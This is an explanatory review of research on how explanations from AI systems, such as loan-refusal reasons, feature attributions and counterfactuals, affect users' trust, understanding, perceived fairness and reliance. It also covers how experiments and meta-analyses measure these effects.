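# How explanations from AI systems affect users' trust, perceived transparency, understanding, usability and perceived fairness, and how studies measure these effects

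## Where does the list of five effects come from, and what does each word mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and interfaces that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. It is needed because most current systems, such as neural networks, turn inputs into decisions using a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody, including the developers, can read a reason directly from those numbers. Much of the field is engineering work on how to extract reasons. A smaller body of research examines how the reasons affect the people who receive them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023) sorts those effects into five: trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness.

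Researchers do not all use these everyday words in the same way, so the example of a refused loan helps clarify their meanings. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal letters for lenders in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In the letter for automated scoring, the lender tells the applicant that her application did not earn enough points and gives four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit report.

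For this applicant, trust is whether she believes the scoring system would judge a second application properly, when she cannot be sure it would and could lose out if it didn't. Transparency is how far she feels she can see how the system reached the refusal. Understandability is whether she grasps what the system does well enough to predict, for example, whether two more bank references would have got her the loan. Usability is whether the letter lets her work out her next step without much time or effort. Fairness is whether she thinks the refusal was just. She might understand that her occupation lowered her score and still think that outrageous.

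The bank's loan officer may see the same four factors beside a recommendation to refuse, but has to decide whether to follow it. In *How to explain AI systems to end users*, Laato, Tiainen and colleagues (2022) count as end users both people who operate a system, like the officer, and people affected by its decisions, like the applicant. An experiment can measure whether participants follow good advice if they act as the officer, but usually not if they act as the applicant, who has no advice to follow.

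### Kinds of explanation

The refusal letter is a partial feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input contributed to an output. The letter names the inputs but leaves out the amounts. A fuller version might list bank references at minus 30 points, occupation at minus 20 and income at plus 25 (invented figures). Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the American rules for these letters, the lender must name the factors it actually scored and may not omit a principal one, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without explaining that she had moved in too recently. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

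Even for so short a list, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or those on which she scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose she earned 10 points for occupation and 10 for bank references. People who only just passed averaged 30 for occupation and 20 for bank references, while all applicants averaged 20 and 30. The main reason is occupation under the first comparison and bank references under the second, and both are honest explanations of the same score from the same system.

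A points table lists the amounts, but for an opaque model, software has to estimate them. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for applications similar to this one. Methods that use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the score among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could enter. Both kinds of estimate can misdescribe the model.

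A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have offered it if she had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates the question of why the bank refused her from the question of what she can do about it. "Credit score too low" answers the first question, but only the counterfactual gives her something to do. Acting on it will get her the loan only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies.

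A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified if she had either cut her debt by $5,000 and raised her savings by half, or found a job that paid $500 a week more. Both statements are true of the model. Which one helps her depends on how hard each change would be for her, which the bank does not know.

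An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. For instance, it might show a loan applicant three similar applicants, two of whom the bank refused. Some researchers classify counterfactuals as example-based explanations too, since "you, but with $50,000 instead of $45,000 and no debt" describes an imaginary customer. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) does so, but notes that other example-based explanations don't show what would have to change to get a different outcome. For someone reading experiments, that difference matters more than the classification, because researchers often ask people whether they prefer past cases or a statement of what would change the result.

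Rules are the remaining common kind of explanation. An invented rule for the loan is to refuse it if the credit report has more than five inquiries this year and the applicant has no bank reference. Software can derive such a rule afterwards to summarize an opaque model. The bank can also build its system out of rules from the start, which makes the model its own explanation, with nothing left out.

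Any of these may concern one decision or the whole model. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, discuss this as the scope of an explanation. A local explanation gives the reasons this applicant was refused. A global explanation describes how the system treats applicants in general, such as by giving payment history more weight than income. The applicant probably wants a local explanation, while an auditor who suspects that the system penalises certain occupations needs a global one.

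European law requires more from a lender than a list of factors. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a dispute that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), whoever makes such an assessment must describe the procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Because this standard depends on what a person can understand, lawyers cannot fully judge whether an explanation meets it by reading the explanation themselves, and it has to be tested on people.

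### How the list arose

The list began as an inventory of what researchers had studied. Laato and colleagues searched two large databases in October 2020, found 808 separate records, and screened them down to 19 empirical studies of explanations for end users. They found six more in reference lists, bringing the total to 25. The reviewers recorded every goal that each study had measured or investigated, then merged those with similar meanings, putting intelligibility, comprehensibility and interpretability under understandability, and justice under fairness. The five resulting clusters were understandability, trustworthiness, transparency, controllability and fairness.

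Of the 25 studies, 15 came under understandability, ten under trustworthiness, seven under transparency, three under controllability (the user's sense of being in control of the system) and two under fairness. Some studies fell into more than one cluster. Usability also came up, but Laato and colleagues set it aside, along with ease of use and satisfaction, as a general goal with no particular connection to machine learning.

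Haque and colleagues ran their own search in July 2022 and kept 58 empirical studies, 45 of them conference papers. For categories, they write that they "adopted" the objectives of Laato and colleagues; they did not derive new ones from the studies. But the categories they list are trust, transparency, usability, understandability and fairness, with usability in place of controllability. They don't explain the change, which is odd because Islam is an author of both reviews and the later one twice lists the original five, including controllability.

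Control may have been merged into usability rather than dropped. One of the three studies behind controllability was a 2018 study by Oh and colleagues, in which people drew together with an AI system and wanted to stay in charge. Haque and colleagues list the same study under trust and usability, and their discussion of usability also draws on users of navigation systems who wanted to feel in control. Still, this is only a guess, and usability has only three entries in their summary table, the fewest of the five effects. Studies are loosely categorized elsewhere in the table too. A study of pathologists is listed under understandability in one row and under trust in another.

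So the five effects are headings for sorting studies. Neither review tested whether users' own answers fall into these five groups, which would require data from users rather than a review of published studies. Zhang and colleagues cite the five effects but sort the measures in their sample into six groups, including the inherent qualities of an explanation, the user's experience, and records of how people interact with it. The survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues uses another scheme. The five are worth keeping only because they are familiar and cover most of what experimenters have asked about.

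Haque and colleagues wrote a narrative review, so they also did not pool effect sizes, that is, put the results of many experiments on a common scale and average them. When they write that a style of explanation raises trust, the reader learns that at least one cited study supports the claim, but not how large the effect was or how many other studies looked for it and found nothing. They also proposed, but did not test, a causal model in which the qualities of an explanation (its format and how complete, accurate and up to date it is) and its timing influence the five effects, which then influence whether people adopt and use AI.

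Among the gaps in the research, they list the lack of a measurement approach for trust, transparency, understandability and usability, and they suggest that researchers adapt existing scales or design and validate new ones. They leave fairness out of that entry without explaining why. Because four of its five headings lack an agreed measure, the review can direct readers to relevant findings but cannot establish how well explanations work.

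### What the five words mean

Part of the difficulty is that the definitions describe different kinds of things. Laato and colleagues define transparency as the amount of information disclosed about the system, which is a fact about the system and its owner. They define fairness as the user's subjective perception that decisions feel right and just. They define understandability as the degree to which users can form an accurate mental model of how the system works, which depends on both what the user believes and whether it is true.

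Each of the five effects is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from users' answers or behaviour. For each one, it helps to distinguish between how the system is, what users say about it, and what they do.

| Effect | How the system is | What users say | What users do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | How often its scores are right | Ratings of trust | Follow or reject its advice |
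| Transparency | How much the lender discloses | Perceived transparency | Open or ignore the details on offer |
| Understandability | How simple the scoring model is | Perceived understanding | Pass or fail a test on the system |
| Usability | How the letter or screen is laid out | Satisfaction, reported effort | Finish the task, with what speed and errors |
| Fairness | Whether it treats like applicants alike | Perceived fairness | Contest a decision, or spot a biased one |

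Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. A loan officer under time pressure may rely on a system she does not trust. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so an officer who accepts every recommendation relies on the system too much unless it is always right.

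Perceived transparency is the extent to which users feel they can see how a system reaches its outputs. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the system, and objective understanding is how well they do on a test of what it does and why. One such test is forward simulation, in which the experimenter shows users a new input, such as a loan application, and asks them to predict the system's output. Perceived and objective understanding can differ because users can feel well informed and still be wrong. In a 2020 qualitative study, Ngo and colleagues asked Netflix users how its recommendations worked. Laato and colleagues report that some users thought the service used far more information about them than it did, while others did not know that it used other customers' data.

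Usability is how effectively and efficiently people can reach their goals with a system, and how satisfied they are with it, so it covers both performance and opinion. It is closely tied to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. A longer explanation may give the loan officer more useful information but also tire her. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or a decision process to be, which can differ from how fair it actually is. People might rate a biased system as quite fair if it explains its decision in a courteous, well-reasoned letter.

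Ratings of this sort are self-reports, meaning that researchers ask people about their own beliefs or feelings, usually on a rating scale. Self-reports are well suited to finding out whether applicants feel fairly treated, because applicants know their own feelings best. They are much weaker evidence of understanding, because people who have missed something important about a system often do not know that they have missed it.

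### How a typical experiment works

Most of the experiments share a basic plan. In an invented example, 100 people play the role of a loan officer. Each person sees twenty applications, each with a recommendation from an AI system, and decides whether to lend. At the end, everyone rates statements such as "I trust this system" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some people also see an explanation of each recommendation. The others are in the control condition, the group used for comparison. Because both groups see the recommendations, the experiment tests the effect of the explanations. If the control group had no AI system at all, a difference between the groups could come from the recommendations, the explanations or both.

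In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each person to one version. In a within-subjects design, everyone uses both versions, and researchers compare each person's responses to the two. The within-subjects design needs fewer participants because it removes differences between people who rate everything a seven and people who never go above four. The drawback is that using the first version affects responses to the second. An officer who has seen explanations for ten files still has what they learned about the system when the explanations are removed. Researchers vary the order of the versions to balance this effect, but that does not remove it.

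The 100 articles that Zhang and colleagues reviewed report 121 user studies, of which 65 were purely quantitative, 20 were qualitative (mostly interviews) and 36 mixed both methods. Forty-six of the quantitative studies were experiments. Of these, 22 recruited participants through online crowdwork platforms, and only one was a field experiment, in which people used the system in their own lives for four days. Samples ranged from 3 to 680 people, and 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100. The typical participant therefore answers questions once, about a decision that doesn't affect them.

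One standard form of result is a correlation, which measures how closely two things rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. If ratings of understanding and trust in the invented experiment correlate at 0.5, people who say they understand the system better tend to trust it more, but with many exceptions. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, which means the two ratings share about a quarter of their variation. The correlation doesn't show that understanding produces trust. Trust may make people feel that they understand, or some people may give high ratings whatever the question.

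The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In an invented example, trust averages 4.9 with explanations and 4.5 without, and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the SMD is 0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the group given explanations trusts the system more than about 66% of the control group; with no effect, the figure would be 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale. It also means that the same 0.4-point gap would give an SMD of 0.2 if the standard deviation were 2.0.

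By the usual conventions, an experiment with 50 people in each of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true SMD is about 0.56 or more. If explanations shift trust by 0.2 or 0.3, most studies of that size will miss the effect, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it. A study of 60 people that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

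Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is the usual remedy. It also reports heterogeneity, written I², which is the share of the variation between study results that chance does not account for. To calculate it, analysts add up how far each study's result lies from the pooled average, giving more weight to precise studies, and call the total Q. If the results varied only by chance, Q would be close to the number of studies minus one. Suppose ten studies have a Q of 45. Chance accounts for about 9 of the 45, so I² is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%.

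With an I² of 80%, the average effect of 0.3 may describe hardly any of the ten studies. Explanations might have raised trust by 0.7 among loan officers with a reliable system and lowered it slightly among applicants who had just been refused a loan. But I² is the share of variation in the results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, and it doesn't measure how large those differences are. Very large studies can also reach 80% when their results differ by trivial amounts, so I² means little without checking how far apart the results are.

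## Do explanations make people trust an AI system more?

Explanations increase trust slightly on average, though adding one to a particular system can also have no effect or lower trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. Their main estimate of the correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). It comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

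With a correlation of 0.196, explainability and trust share only about 4% of their variation (0.196² = 0.038). If both follow bell curves, about 56% of people who rate a system above average for explainability will also trust it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The results also differ between studies, with an I² of 78%. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The link between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost none to fairly strong, depending on the setting.

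The paper is careless in places. Atf and Lewis classify a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak and call theirs weak in the results, but they call it moderate in the abstract and in their discussion of publication bias. They also report the random-effects result twice, with different figures. The second version is 0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210 and a Z value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 7.68. These figures are inconsistent, because a Z of 7.68 would imply an interval of about 0.14 to 0.24. The correlation is small and positive in both versions, so these errors matter less than which variables Atf and Lewis correlated.

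Atf and Lewis kept only studies that reported statistics such as correlation coefficients and composite reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of related questions. These statistics are typical of surveys in which the same people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. The sample sizes also suggest surveys. The narrow interval around the paper's simpler, fixed-effects estimate implies about 35,000 participants in total, or about 390 per study, whereas two thirds of the user studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100. Atf and Lewis sort their 90 studies by topic, algorithm, interface and measure of trust, but not by whether researchers assigned explanations at random.

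Survey researchers don't add or remove explanations, so the 0.2 mostly measures how closely two opinions are correlated. Experiments are needed to find out how adding an explanation affects trust, and they have found increases, decreases and no change.

### After a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports a field experiment with 103 people taking an online course. Each wrote an essay, graded it themselves, and then received a grade that an algorithm computed from their classmates' marks. The grade counted towards a certificate, so they had something to lose, unlike most participants in research on AI explanations.

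Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner one of three messages. The shortest gave the grade and said it came from classmates. The middle one added that a statistical procedure had adjusted the marks for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. The longest also showed the raw marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Learners answered four questions on the same page, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

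| Message | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and how the algorithm adjusts marks | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The same, plus the raw marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Which message learners saw made no significant difference to their average trust in the system. But disappointed learners' trust was more than a point lower than satisfied learners' when they saw the shortest or longest message, while the two groups had similar trust when they saw the middle one. Kizilcec concluded that designers should explain neither too little nor too much.

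That advice has spread more widely than the data support. The 103 learners fall into six groups of about 17. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners for each message but did not separately test the rise from 3.02 to 3.72, which could easily be due to chance in groups that small. The gap also closed partly because satisfied learners who read the middle message scored 0.48 lower than those who saw only the grade.

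The middle message gave learners an assurance as well as an explanation, because it told them that the algorithm corrected for unfair graders. The trust score also included a question on how well learners understood the grading, so explaining the grading could raise the score without making anyone trust the system more.

The firmer result is that people trusted the system less when its output was worse than they expected. Other researchers have since tested this finding with larger samples and with outputs that were actually wrong.

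### Accuracy counts for more than explanation

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues ran such a test in the summer of 2022 and published it in 2026 as *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. They asked 218 people to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each CV came with an algorithm's score for the applicant's suitability. Three scores matched the judgement of a small panel of psychology students who specialised in personnel work, and the other three were 40% too low.

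Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart also contained an error that a reader could catch. In one case, the chart showed that an applicant's final grade had greatly lowered their score, although the grade on their CV was above average. The researchers expected the charts to help people notice the wrong scores.

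Participants trusted the algorithm more when its scores were accurate than when they were wrong, with average ratings of 2.97 and 2.53 on a 5-point scale, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The charts did not change rated trust, but they raised perceived understanding from 2.58 to 3.04, and people who saw them gave ratings closer to the algorithm's wrong scores.

Hunsicker and colleagues attribute the trust gap to violated expectations. An inaccurate score raised participants' ratings of how unexpected the score was by 0.62 points, and each extra point of unexpectedness was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.45, which would account for about the whole 0.44-point gap. Two things weaken this evidence. Participants rated unexpectedness and trust at the same time, so those who already distrusted the algorithm may have called its scores unexpected for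 that reason. The researchers had also preregistered a different analysis and gave expectations this central role only afterwards.

An earlier experiment covered a much wider range of accuracy. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people act as moderators for a company's social media. They labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a system's labels and could change their minds. The system's labels were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the system, and others saw highlights on four random words. The 286 valid participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, with these average scores:

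| System's accuracy | No explanation | True highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Without explanations, trust scores were one point higher for the most accurate system than for the least accurate, a difference of about two standard deviations. No explanation raised trust at any level of accuracy. For the system that was nearly always right, even truthful highlights were associated with lower trust.

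Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasoning. The system picks words by statistical association, so someone happy with its labels may find its reasons strange. With about 32 people in each of the nine groups, a fall of 0.3 is near the limit of what the study could detect. Four highlighted words are also a limited explanation. Behaviour changed in the opposite direction to the ratings. People who saw true highlights more often followed the best system when it made one of its rare errors, although each of them had at most one chance to do so.

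A side result from the same study illustrates how much a system's accuracy affects people's other judgements of it. The worst system was the best one with its labels reversed, so the two were equally easy to predict, but participants rated the worst about 2 out of 5 for predictability and the best about 3.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues also found that accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. In their experiment, people estimated jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system. Trust was higher when the advice was accurate, and it grew over the 20 cases. Whether the explanations were human-like made no difference overall, although human-like ones increased trust in the more accurate model. The experiment compared styles of explanation, so it is weaker evidence on whether giving an explanation at all increases trust.

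### More trust, or more success?

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports the experimental results that look most favourable to explanations. It used the same 19-item questionnaire as Papenmeier and colleagues and studied Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a machine when nobody knows the formula that links settings to results. The software tries some settings, estimates how others would perform, and chooses what to try next.

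The 213 participants operated a simulated egg cooker, moving sliders for things like the egg's mass and the altitude until they got a soft-boiled egg. For the first three eggs, they saw only the system's recommended settings, which were slightly off. For the next three, they also saw an explanation of which settings to adjust and, in most cases, within what range. A third of the participants got the explanation as rules, a third as a bar chart, and the rest as text.

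Trust rose in all three groups. On a scale from 19 to 95, it rose from 56.4 to 59.9 with rules, from 60.2 to 62.8 with charts and from 59.3 to 60.9 with text. Across all participants, the increase was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The formats did not differ significantly. The group with rules gained the most, but its final score was still slightly below the starting score of the group with charts.

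Participants always cooked the eggs with explanations second, after practising on a training egg and three eggs without explanations. No group cooked the second set without explanations, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of practice. The share of perfect eggs also rose from 29% in the first half to 54% in the second, and this success could have increased participants' trust in the machine whether or not they understood it.

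Scores on the separate parts of the questionnaire fit that suspicion. Scores for how understandable and predictable the system was stayed at 3.3, while scores for the general tendency to trust automated systems rose from 2.8 to 3.0. Getting several good eggs in a row might make people more trusting of machines in general, but it isn't obvious why an explanation of one egg cooker would.

The explanations probably caused some of the better results, but they did so by giving extra advice. A list of the two or three settings worth changing is a second recommendation, and a better one than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues have good evidence that this sort of explanation is useful, but much less evidence that knowing a system's reasons makes people trust it.

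### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation might raise trust even if it explains nothing. This idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the researcher said they had to make copies, which didn't explain why they should go first. Langer and colleagues called such information "placebic", from placebo.

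In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock diet app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, such as one saying that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The other ten read how the app calculated calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation was.

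Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

This result is striking, but it comes from very few people. If the explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as zero to four would still occur about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result, because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed the promise, which the group without explanations never saw.

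Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, ran a larger experiment with explanations that had content but no connection to how the system worked. They asked 162 people to make predictions that are hard for a layperson, such as whether someone was at high risk of a stroke or whether a water source was safe to drink. A supposed AI system then gave its own prediction, which was picked at random and was right in half the cases. Some participants also read a justification, for instance that 86% of people with similar values in the records were at low risk. The figure came from real data, but the system had not used it.

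People who read the justifications had 2.7 times the control group's odds of giving a higher trust rating (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.3). For example, if 40% of the control group had agreed that they trusted the system, about 64% of those who read the justifications would have. People who read the justifications also switched to the system's answer more often when it contradicted their own.

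Other researchers have found that poor explanations can instead lower trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some participants what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI system reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the system than those who saw no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

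### What people might be doing with an explanation

The studies only partly support the idea that people treat an explanation as evidence of a system's competence. If they do, sensible explanations should raise trust and silly ones should not. Three findings fit this idea. One is Nourani's result. Another is from Papenmeier's experiment, where trust in the 76% accurate system fell by 0.4 points with random highlights but did not fall with true ones. The third is that people trusted Kahr's accurate model more when its explanations were human-like. But good explanations should also produce more trust than no explanation, and in Papenmeier's experiment they never did. The clearest gain from truthful explanations came in the egg cooker study, where practice and success could account for it.

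Alternatively, the mere presence of an explanation may reassure people. A developer who explains a system looks honest and capable, and most people won't check the explanation. This account fits the results for the diet app and the random predictions, and Hunsicker and colleagues favour it for their finding that charts kept people close to wrong scores. It doesn't easily explain the results for the Eurovision songs or the random highlights, which should have been as reassuring as the true ones. It may also hold only when little is at stake. In the photocopier study, an empty reason worked as well as a real one only when the favour was small, and Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app.

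Explanations can also lower trust by exposing a system's faults. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted an image classifier less after learning that it had recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The lower scores for Papenmeier's best system may have a similar cause. Kizilcec's longest message might be another example, since it showed disappointed learners the raw marks, although he thinks it either confused them or drew their attention back to the bad grade. Hunsicker's results with job applicants are harder to explain this way. The charts contained errors that anyone could have found by checking the CV, yet people who saw the charts were no more surprised by the bad scores than people who didn't.

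Sadeghi and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by considering whether users can check the output themselves. People can see whether a tweet is offensive, so their trust depends on the system's accuracy, but if they can't tell whether water is safe, they have to rely on other things, including the explanation. This fits most of the experiments, including Papenmeier's, but not the one on Eurovision songs, where people could hardly check the prediction and bogus explanations still made them trust the system less. Sadeghi and colleagues also tested only misleading explanations of tasks that are hard to check. To test their idea, they would need to run the same experiment with an easy task too.

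People probably respond in the same way whether an explanation shows the system's competence or exposes its faults. They read the reasons, compare them with what they know, and trust the system more or less depending on how the reasons look. When they can't or don't make that comparison, the explanation can still reassure them. For rated trust, the evidence for pure reassurance comes from one experiment of reasonable size, in which the explanations cited real data, and one with 30 people. These experiments don't show that any explanation will increase trust.

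### When a rise in trust is a bad result

In Sadeghi's experiment, explanations increased participants' trust in a system that was no better than a coin toss. Judged by average trust ratings, those explanations were among the most successful in this literature. Trust in the wolf classifier fell, which was the right result because the classifier would presumably have failed on a wolf in a green field.

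Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement, which means showing people selected information so that they trust a system, from trust empowerment, which means giving them what they need to decide for themselves. A company that judges its explanations by trust ratings has an incentive to practise enforcement, because a flattering explanation may score better than an honest one. In a separate essay, Atf and Lewis point to a tension between explanations, which encourage people to keep examining a system critically, and full trust, which means no longer constantly doubting it. An effective explanation may therefore make people more watchful.

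A better test is whether explanations widen the gap in trust between a good system and a bad one. Only experiments that vary accuracy can show this, and in the two with usable figures, explanations did not widen the gap. In Papenmeier's experiment, the gap between the best and worst systems was 1.0 points without explanations, 0.8 with true highlights and 0.7 with random ones. In Hunsicker's experiment, the gap between accurate and inaccurate scores was about the same with charts as without.

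## Does higher trust lead people to rely on the right advice?

People who trust a system more tend to follow it more, including when it is wrong. Explanations improve decisions only if they lead people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Trust ratings don't measure this, so researchers have to record which advice people follow.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's advice. It exaggerates reliance because it counts a loan officer as relying on a recommendation to refuse an application even if she would have refused it anyway.

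Many experimenters ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) report both the switch rate and how often people's final answers agree with the system's. They consider the switch rate stricter because switching is a deliberate act. A drawback is that people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Some researchers also call switching a measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

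Neither rate shows whether people were right to follow the advice, so researchers count right and wrong advice separately. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. When the system disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time overall, 48% when the system was right and 34% when it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the system contradicted one.

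To see why the separate counts matter, suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay, with advice that is right in 80 cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

There are only two possible answers, so she is correct whenever she rejects wrong advice. She gets 72 + 12 = 84 cases right without explanations and 76 + 8 = 84 with them. She agrees with the advice in eight more cases, and her trust rating may well have risen too, but the bank is no better off. She now follows 95% of the right advice instead of 90%, but also 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the two changes cancel out.

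More generally, let p be the share of advice that is right. If explanations raise the rate of following right advice by r and the rate of following wrong advice by w, the share of correct decisions changes by p × r − (1 − p) × w. For the loan officer, the change is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.

Now suppose that explanations are merely persuasive and raise both rates by 10 percentage points. If the advice is right 80% of the time, users' accuracy still improves by 6 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore find that explanations improve accuracy even when they don't help users tell right advice from wrong.

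### Experiments with evenly matched people and systems

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the system alone would usually have done better. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who estimated house prices with a model's help were off by $232,000 on average, compared with $200,000 for the model alone.

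In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people and the system were closer in ability. In the first experiment, 72 people guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 65% of the time on their own, and the system was right 75%. After each guess, they chose between their own answer and the system's, gaining 5 cents if the final answer was right and losing 2 cents if it was wrong. Half of them also saw a confidence score, the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

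People who saw the scores relied on the system more when it was over 80% confident, while the others relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a score. The researchers had thought the chart might make people more cautious when the system was unsure, because it might show no strong reason in either direction. But they switched about as often when the system was unsure as when it was confident, much like people who saw only its prediction. Nine people are too few to show that such charts never help, although confidence scores had a visible effect in a group of the same size.

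Even the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. Records that were hard for the system were also hard for people, so those who doubted the advice after seeing a low score and kept their own answer were no more likely to be right.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,626 people and keeping about 100 in each group after screening. Participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the system was about as accurate as people. The control group saw the system's advice with a confidence score, and the other groups also saw explanations.

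On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system were right 88% of the time. Adding any type of explanation to the advice and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

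On the beer reviews and logic questions, as with the invented loan officer, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also showed people arguments for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. This made people agree with the low-confidence advice less often but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

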